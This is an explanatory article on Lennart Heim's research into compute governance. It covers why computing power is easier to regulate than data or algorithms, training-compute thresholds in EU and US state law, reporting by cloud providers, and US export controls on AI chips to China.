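# Lennart Heim's research on compute governance, and compute governance at MATS

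## Who Lennart Heim is and why he studies computing power

Lennart Heim researches AI governance, the study of which laws, institutions and norms should guide artificial intelligence. He focuses on compute, which means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems and the chips that supply it. Compute governance means using that supply to monitor, steer or limit what people do with AI. For example, a government might require reports from the owners of large data centres or stop certain buyers from getting the best chips.

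Heim has a background in computer engineering and studied at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich. In 2021 he published a series of essays called "Transformative AI and Compute". "Transformative AI" is the field's term for AI that would change society on a very large scale. He also co-founded Epoch, now Epoch AI, which researches and gathers data on the growth of AI and its inputs. By June 2023, when Wiblin and Harris (2023) published the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he was working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). From January 2024 to December 2025 he was an associate information scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He led the compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and was a professor at its graduate school, according to Just Security's author page *Lennart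 Heim*. GovAI's profile *Lennart Heim* lists him as an adjunct fellow.

The 2021 essays already contained the argument he has worked on since. Heim summarises it in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a reading list with the same title as the essays. He argues that governments can enforce limits on compute more easily than limits on data or algorithms, because compute is specialised, expensive and highly centralised, and it needs floor space and electricity. He made a more modest case in ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*, saying that compute may be only a third of what goes into AI, but nobody can do AI without processors, and somebody should be studying them. His other reason for studying compute comes from forecasting, which he does to a high standard on a public platform. He told RAND that the time to alert policymakers is when a trend is exponential, and that he and his colleagues had found such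 a trend in AI compute.

### What compute is

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it means doing arithmetic with them. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip. AI chips do many operations at once and fetch data from memory quickly. A 2020 estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, included in Heim's reading list, puts them ten to a thousand times ahead of ordinary processors on machine-learning work.

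During training, software runs an enormous dataset through the model and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the model's predictions. Inference is using the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running a single copy of it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of that time, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, and they assume that a developer gets 30% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 2,100 years to do the training, and 20,000 chips, the size of a cluster that Amazon's cloud division had announced, would need about 39 days. Running one copy of the finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips.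 Running models, or inference, still uses most AI compute because so many people use them all day. Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference, and Amazon's cloud division put the share of its own workload at 90%.

The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up the difference by spending more.

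They are still spending, though growth has slowed from its peak. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Total capacity would keep growing even if the quarterly additions levelled off. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes.

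### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The fullest statement of the case is the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Heim is one of its nineteen authors and one of three corresponding authors. Several of the others worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how governments regulate AI. Heim, Anderljung and two other co-authors summarized the paper in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, where they call suspicion on this point "healthy" and add that no author necessarily endorses every statement.

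The argument has two premises. The first is that compute matters a great deal to the most capable models. Under the "scaling laws" that researchers have found, a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows, although its performance on any particular practical task can still jump unexpectedly. The second premise is that governments can control compute in practice. To support it, the authors use their own judgement to rate compute and the other inputs to AI on four properties.

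| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium |

Large AI clusters are hard to hide. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Data centres this large need permits and power contracts and are visible in satellite pictures, whereas a dataset or an algorithm can be stored on a hard drive. This part of the case has probably grown stronger because the sites are now much bigger. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in one AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. But an inspector can learn little from a picture of a building about the work inside it. Most large data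 centres do ordinary computing, and a determined state could put one underground at extra cost.

Chips are excludable, which means that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Two users also cannot have the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. With chips, a government can restrict even users who only rent them. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

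The trained model is the weak point because it, too, is a file. Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium but concede that the comparison fails for trained models. A bomb design is often of little use without the material and skill to build the bomb, whereas someone with moderate expertise can use a published model without paying to train one.

Compute is also measurable. Inspectors can count chips, and every type of chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Multiplying the chips' speed by their number and running time gives an upper limit on the FLOP a cluster can have used for training. A dataset's size can be measured too, but its value depends on its quality, and there is no obvious unit for how good an algorithm is. But FLOP/s is an incomplete measure even for chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of inference capacity that also accounts for memory and communication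 between chips.

The supply chain for AI chips is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. When the paper appeared, Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip. A rule that binds a few such firms therefore affects nearly everyone who uses advanced AI chips. Data has no similar bottleneck. The concentration can change, though. Nvidia accounted for a little over 60% of all AI chip compute in January 2026, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. The two shares measure different things, so the fall is smaller than it looks.

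### What governments can do with it

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to punish harmful uses of AI, as they do with most products, but think this alone is inadequate for the most severe risks. Copies of a model run on so little hardware that no regulator could find them all. Even a small, harmless-looking deployment might help someone design a pathogen, and that design would then spread. They are therefore interested in acting earlier, during training, while a developer still needs thousands of chips in one place. They sort the possible actions into three kinds and disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

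The first kind gives a government visibility into who is building what. One example is an international registry of AI chips. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, each chip would carry a unique identifier, and auditors would check the registry for missing chips. Anyone evading the registry would need unregistered chips, and factories that can make AI chips are extraordinarily hard to build. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted something like a register of everybody with more than 5,000 chips. Reports from cloud providers on their largest customers would serve the same purpose.

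Allocation changes who gets compute. For example, the National AI Research Resource in the United States gives academics and others outside the big companies access to computing power they could not afford. The authors also sketch a far more ambitious idea, a reserve through which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price and release them faster or slower, much as a central bank manages money. They are wary of this idea because the reserve would cost a great deal up front, would probably push up prices, and would give its managers a power over a whole technical field that societies rarely entrust to anyone.

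Enforcement is the ability to stop or punish a breach of the rules. A cloud provider could require a developer to hand over the results of an independent audit before a large deployment, and cut off access if the developer later broke the terms. The authors propose that regulators set the conditions, because a provider earns money by granting access. They also discuss limits built into the chips, which they call highly speculative.

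### The paper's warnings and guardrails

The privacy worry is that computing can reveal details of people's lives and companies' secrets. Heim gave Wiblin and Harris the example of Netflix, which can rent computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video streaming, because Amazon does not see what runs on them. A regulator that collected details of every frontier training run would hold information that rival companies and foreign intelligence services wanted. Sastry and colleagues point out that an employee could do damage just by moving from the regulator to a competing firm.

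Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned". They warn that regulating compute could slow digital industries, which have grown quickly in part because nobody needs permission to compute. If the threshold for customer checks stayed fixed, checks that now apply to a few giant companies would cover more and more of the industry as everyone used more compute. Heim and colleagues worry at least as much about concentrated power. Companies could capture the regulator, officials could abuse their control of a vital resource, and hackers could target a remote off-switch.

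The paper proposes five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale AI compute and non-AI chips out of it. In 2022 high-end AI chips for data centres were about one in 400,000 of all chips made.
- Protect privacy in the design. Providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, for billing, and a regulator may need little else.
- Keep advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security.
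- Review the thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write legal safeguards into the rules, among them limits on what regulators may ask for, protection for whistleblowers and review by courts.

To support the first guardrail, the authors estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US order required developers to report, would cost at least $100 million in the cloud. Their own inputs imply over $500 million. At $5.60 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for a run the size of GPT-4's, and 10²⁶ operations is five times that size. The threshold was therefore even further beyond a university laboratory's budget than they claimed.

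Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and some dangerous capabilities never required much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, and researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. The authors reply that the same progress also helps whoever has the most compute, so the newest capabilities should still appear first among a few large developers whom a government can watch. That holds only while scaling keeps improving models and nobody learns to spread a big training run efficiently over many small sites. A government that follows the first guardrail will therefore see risky capabilities gradually become possible on hardware that it has promised to leave alone. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and want society to use the large,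 governable machines in the meantime to build defences against what will later be possible on small ones. Heim made the same concession to Wiblin and Harris in 2023, saying that compute governance "buys us a couple of more years".

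## Training-compute thresholds and reporting by cloud providers

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model or the company that trains it. Heim and Leonie Koessler, a colleague at GovAI, argued for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" but think it is the best tool available for deciding which models a regulator should look at first.

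### Compute as a first filter

Their reasoning builds on the scaling laws. Better performance on the training task tends to bring more capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it fails. Neither relationship is exact, since some abilities get worse with scale before they get better, and the harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can cope.

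Heim and Koessler therefore argue that regulators should use the threshold to identify models that might be dangerous and to make developers pay to find out whether they are. Tests of the model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. A few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, can start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the tests find nothing worrying. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it poses to society, even though the number of users isn't a measure of harm.

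Capability tests would make a poor first filter because nobody can run them until a model exists. They also take a lot of work, small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could choose flattering tests or train the model to do badly on them. Compute has few of these problems. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers work out how much compute they need before they start, and a regulator can demand good security before training begins. Reporting the amount takes almost no effort, and an outsider can check it without seeing the developer's code. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold also gets a weaker model.

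Heim and Koessler think most AI rules, such as those on copyright or discrimination in hiring, should apply regardless of how much compute a model was trained with. They are unsure about compute thresholds for specialised biology models, which need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose ones. A threshold low enough to include these models would cover a great many developers.

### Counting the operations in a training run

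There are two ways to count, and an example shows how one checks the other. The figures are an illustration. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 405 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, on 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

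6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer used 16,000 H100 chips for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, and got 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Then the total is

16,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 6.05 million ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer can do the first sum before training starts, because it needs only the planned size of the model and the dataset. The owner of the chips can do the second without knowing anything about the model. The 40% is the weak spot, since at 30% the answer falls to 2.9 × 10²⁵. But a regulator often needs only an upper limit. Even at full speed for all 70 days, these chips would have done 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so their owner could rule out a run above 10²⁶. (The peak speed is for 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers the chips run about twice as fast, and the limit doubles.)

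This run is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ in American laws. Renting the chips would cost about $48 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume and call optimistic, or $150 million at the $5.60 that Sastry and colleagues used. Few organisations could pay either amount, so a high enough threshold exempts small developers, which is another reason Heim and Koessler favour compute.

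### The laws in December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first US threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ by July 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two states have since adopted the 10²⁶ figure.

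The EU's AI Act has the lowest general threshold. As published in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, for example because it has a large number of users.

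These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can now also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them.

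California's act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A developer above it must publish basic facts about each new model, including its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers above the threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. The act thus uses compute to filter which developers must assess capabilities, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, but it lets each company decide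 which capabilities count as dangerous.

New York's act has the same threshold and most of the same duties, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must also register with a new state office and pay its running costs. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

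It is unclear whether compute plays any part in the voluntary federal testing framework that followed a June 2026 executive order. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### What cloud providers can see and report

All three laws put these duties on the developer and depend, at least at first, on the developer's own count of its training compute. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that the companies that rent out computing power check that count. Banks already verify who their customers are and report suspicious transfers, and large cloud providers would do something similar for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. They would also help protect models from theft, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

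Cloud providers already record the chips and hours they bill for, and they monitor power use and the traffic between computers to keep the machines running. Some also measure how busy each chip is. A provider could use this information to estimate how much computing a customer did, and probably to tell training from inference. A customer can hardly falsify the billing records, though the name on the account is easier to fake. Providers normally can't look at a customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues don't want them to, so a provider could not tell what data went into a model or whether the model had passed a safety test.

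The provider would keep most of this information. It would hand over records in response to a lawful request or if it had good grounds to suspect a violation. Regulators might also require it to report every very large training run. Heim and colleagues give the example of a developer that says it used its chips to train several small models rather than one large one. The provider would compare that statement with its own measurements and flag a mismatch. It could also refuse to start a large run until the customer proved that it had notified the government.

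A reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would affect few customers, though perhaps more than Heim and colleagues suggest. They estimate that reaching it takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. Those inputs give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough.

The 2023 executive order was a first step in this direction. It required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above the threshold, and owners of computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second to report the clusters' locations. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so a smaller cluster could have trained a model above the threshold in three months without having to be reported. The order did not require providers to report American customers, because the emergency powers behind it cover only dealings with foreigners. Heim and colleagues expected that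 closing this gap would take new legislation. California and New York have since passed laws, but neither state required cloud providers to report.

Privacy is a smaller problem within one country than across borders. Data-protection law mainly protects individuals, and the customers here are a handful of large companies. Foreign customers have more reason to worry about government access to their data. American authorities gained access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022 under a foreign-intelligence law, and Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. The EU's top court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, if that country is an ally. Without wide agreement, customers could move to a country with looser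 rules.

Many of the largest developers also have no independent provider to check them. Google trains models in its own data centres, and when the paper appeared OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to the cloud companies they used. A company has little reason to report itself or a business partner. Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower protection, direct inspections and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers independent of their customers. But inspections would give the regulator back much of the work that providers were supposed to take over. The proposal is therefore weakest for the biggest training runs. Customers could also stay below the reporting threshold by splitting a run among several providers.

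### How a fixed threshold ages

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that these counts will reach 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that developers use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divide that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

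The forecast is rough, with 90% ranges of 103 to 306 models for the lower threshold and 45 to 148 for the higher one. The data cover only notable models, so the true totals may be higher. The number of models that regulators must deal with also differs from the total, because the EU, for instance, doesn't regulate models available only in China but may regulate companies that modify someone else's model.

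More models mean more work for regulators. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The median forecast would mean four or five models for each staff member. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described the EU's 10²⁵ threshold as one that caught models at the frontier. By April 2025, the largest models were ten times bigger, and the threshold had become what they call a very cautious one.

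One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest would consistently cover 14 to 16 new models a year. But a model would then escape scrutiny just because another developer had trained a bigger one. Developers also might not know in advance whether the rule covered them, since a rival could keep its largest run secret.

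California requires a yearly review of its threshold, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute thresholds meet all three criteria well, so California will probably keep one in some form.

Another problem is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the saving came from cheaper chips and the rest from better algorithms, which halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months. If general-purpose models improved at that rate, a capability that takes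 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two and a half years. A model with that capability would then fall well below California's threshold without being any safer.

Pilz and colleagues call this the "access effect", since more people can afford a given capability. They contrast it with a "performance effect", in which the same money buys a better model. The biggest spenders should therefore still reach new dangerous capabilities first, as Sastry and colleagues also argued. Overseeing those spenders addresses the worst risks "at least for a time", which fits Heim's remark in the same year that compute governance provides a couple of extra years. But the delay before others catch up can be short. It disappears at once if a developer publishes its trained model, and big spenders lose their lead in any task where performance reaches a ceiling. In biology, extra time to prepare defences may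 not help much if attacking is easier than defending.

Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would keep it at the same level of capability, but it would also cover start-ups and universities, giving the regulator more developers to supervise. Heim and Koessler don't offer a formula for adjusting the threshold, and they would even consider raising it if society has become better at handling a capability. They thought the US government should check its threshold at least every couple of months, much more often than California plans to.

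The count may also leave out compute that matters. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long first stage on a huge dataset. Later stages include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's total compute, and developers repeated it so often that counting it would be a nuisance. But work after pre-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The model in the illustration could then perform like one trained with at least 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still fall below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold up to about ten times lower. They did not expect later stages to let models "leapfrog" others with far more pre-training.

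That expectation dates from 2024. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, and other developers followed. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, and the preamble to the EU's act also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data. The legislators' choice looks safer than Heim and Koessler's, because the compute used in these later stages may not stay small. But neither state counts the compute a finished model uses when it runs, so a developer can get better answers by letting a model work longer on each question without adding to the total.

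Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful measure of risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. In their view, the laws mostly use compute to choose which models to examine, and what happens next depends on the examination. They accept much of her premise and cite her when they call compute a crude proxy. They disagree with her mainly about how fast the link between compute and risk will weaken. Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. If it happens quickly, dangerous models will start to fall below the threshold. That is a worse mistake than putting harmless models through unnecessary tests, because a dangerous model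 below the threshold may get no outside scrutiny.

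## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain buyers or countries. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep the chips from China. Unlike a training-compute threshold, which binds developers a government can already regulate, export controls affect developers in a rival country. This is possible only because the chip supply chain is concentrated and depends on American technology.

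### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The multiplication roughly cancels out the extra speed that chips get from shorter numbers. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives 8-bit speeds for the H100 and for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. Their TPPs are:

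H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The bureau also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, buyers could get round a limit on powerful chips by buying more small ones. Since October 2023, the controls have covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H100 and H20 both have 814 square millimetres of silicon, so their densities are 19.4 and 2.9. The H20 therefore fell just outside the controls.

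Nvidia had already worked around the 2022 rule, which covered only chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. It slowed the data exchange on one of its chips and sold the result to China as the H800.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory. In ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD*, Heim said that Nvidia had given the H20 some of the best memory available. The H20's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's.

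To generate one token with a language model of 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, a chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about two operations per parameter. The H20 can read the whole model 57 times a second, and the H100, at about 3.35 terabytes a second, 48 times. The H20 therefore generates text faster for a single user. The arithmetic uses less than 3% of the H20's processing capacity, so a higher processing speed wouldn't help.

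A provider can serve many users at once, so that each time the chip reads the model from memory, it does work for all of them. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at about 37 users, and the H100 at nearly 300. But each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth, which limits how many users a provider can add. Processing speed matters more for reading a long question than for writing a long answer, and it matters most in training, where the chip processes many tokens together.

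The H20 is much better suited to generating long answers than to training models. Heim pointed out that this had made it more useful over time, because newer models reason at length before they answer and developers train the next models on some of the text these models generate.

These are the figures for the main chips in the debate, based on numbers from IFP, Heim and Epoch AI:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
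|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | about 8,000 | 4.0 |

### Heim's argument about total compute

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He still defended export controls, because he thinks they mainly affect a country's total compute.

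He compares AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many of them, and it has little room to try out new designs. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their leading models, so China has enough to train a few. It has less left for experiments, for a wide range of competing companies and for serving customers at home and abroad. Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as remote employees, in which case a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. (Ten is his rough figure for the American advantage. A chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, which is closer to six to one.)

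He expected the shortage to affect single training runs too if they kept growing. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be much harder to coordinate.

Heim interprets the success of DeepSeek in the same way. The Chinese company's cheap and capable models led many commentators in early 2025 to say that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a US House committee that these figures covered only the final run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. Allen saw some merit in the view that the controls had failed to restrain China, but none in the idea that leading developers no longer need huge numbers of chips. Heim blames the 2022 rule for letting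 DeepSeek buy H800s, and he thinks one strong model is poor evidence about a country's total compute.

That argument supports export controls in principle more than the controls the US actually had. Heim calls their enforcement "too little, too late". TSMC made about 3 million pieces of AI-chip silicon for Huawei through a proxy company, equivalent to about a million H100s. Chinese companies also stockpiled several years' worth of advanced memory after news of a coming ban leaked. Heim still believes the controls have slowed China substantially, though he doesn't estimate how much compute China would have had without them.

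### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump called the chip obsolete and said Huawei had an equivalent. Supporters argued that the sales would take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software.

Heim thought the ban had been right. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies would buy from Huawei as well, because they could not be sure the US would keep selling to them. He also cared more about the number of chips than their quality. American officials estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while Nvidia was projected to sell China a million H20s.

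The comparison holds for inference but not for training. A million H20s have about the same total processing speed as 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, and six times the memory bandwidth. The official figure was probably also too low. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, although many contained foreign parts from its stockpile. In the end, China's regulators blocked imports of the H20.

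In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, the bureau now considers sales case by case, where it used to presume it would refuse them. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders and that China will get no more than half as many units as American customers have received. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

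The rule limits both bandwidth and quantity, Heim's two concerns about the H20. But the limits are generous, and the cap on quantity rises as American purchases increase.

How much this matters depends on the number of chips sold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how far American developers can use the 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) conclude, as Heim's argument implies, that the rules should protect the American lead in total compute, not just keep China a chip generation behind.

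Sales started slowly, and shipments had stalled by the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), while Beijing urged companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese commentators disagree about this policy. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp that wants to buy the best available chips because it fears Chinese AI will otherwise fall behind.

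### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none, and all other countries could buy a limited amount. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private.

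A country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. The allowance could double if the government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests. Large cloud companies could exceed the national limits if they met security standards and kept most of their compute in the US and allied countries.

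In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. Under the framework, other countries got chips in return for security. This bargain works only if buyers can't get similar chips elsewhere. Heim's total-compute argument suggests they couldn't, since a country short of chips has few to export. But the framework's limits also applied to friendly countries, some of which protested, as did the chip industry.

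The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. It did not formally repeal most of the framework until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, and companies were unsure which parts still applied during the eighteen months in between.

### Chinese companies and foreign data centres

The changes of May 2025 seem to have opened a gap. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that companies such as Alibaba could buy servers with Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The rules still required a licence for any buyer headquartered in China, but officials had not enforced this consistently. The government issued guidance to close the gap in May 2026, possibly after many chips had already moved.

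Chinese companies can also rent chips. The November 2026 rule covers data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 760 H100s, which would take five months to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3. Linked data centres count as one. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those going to American companies there. The Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on.

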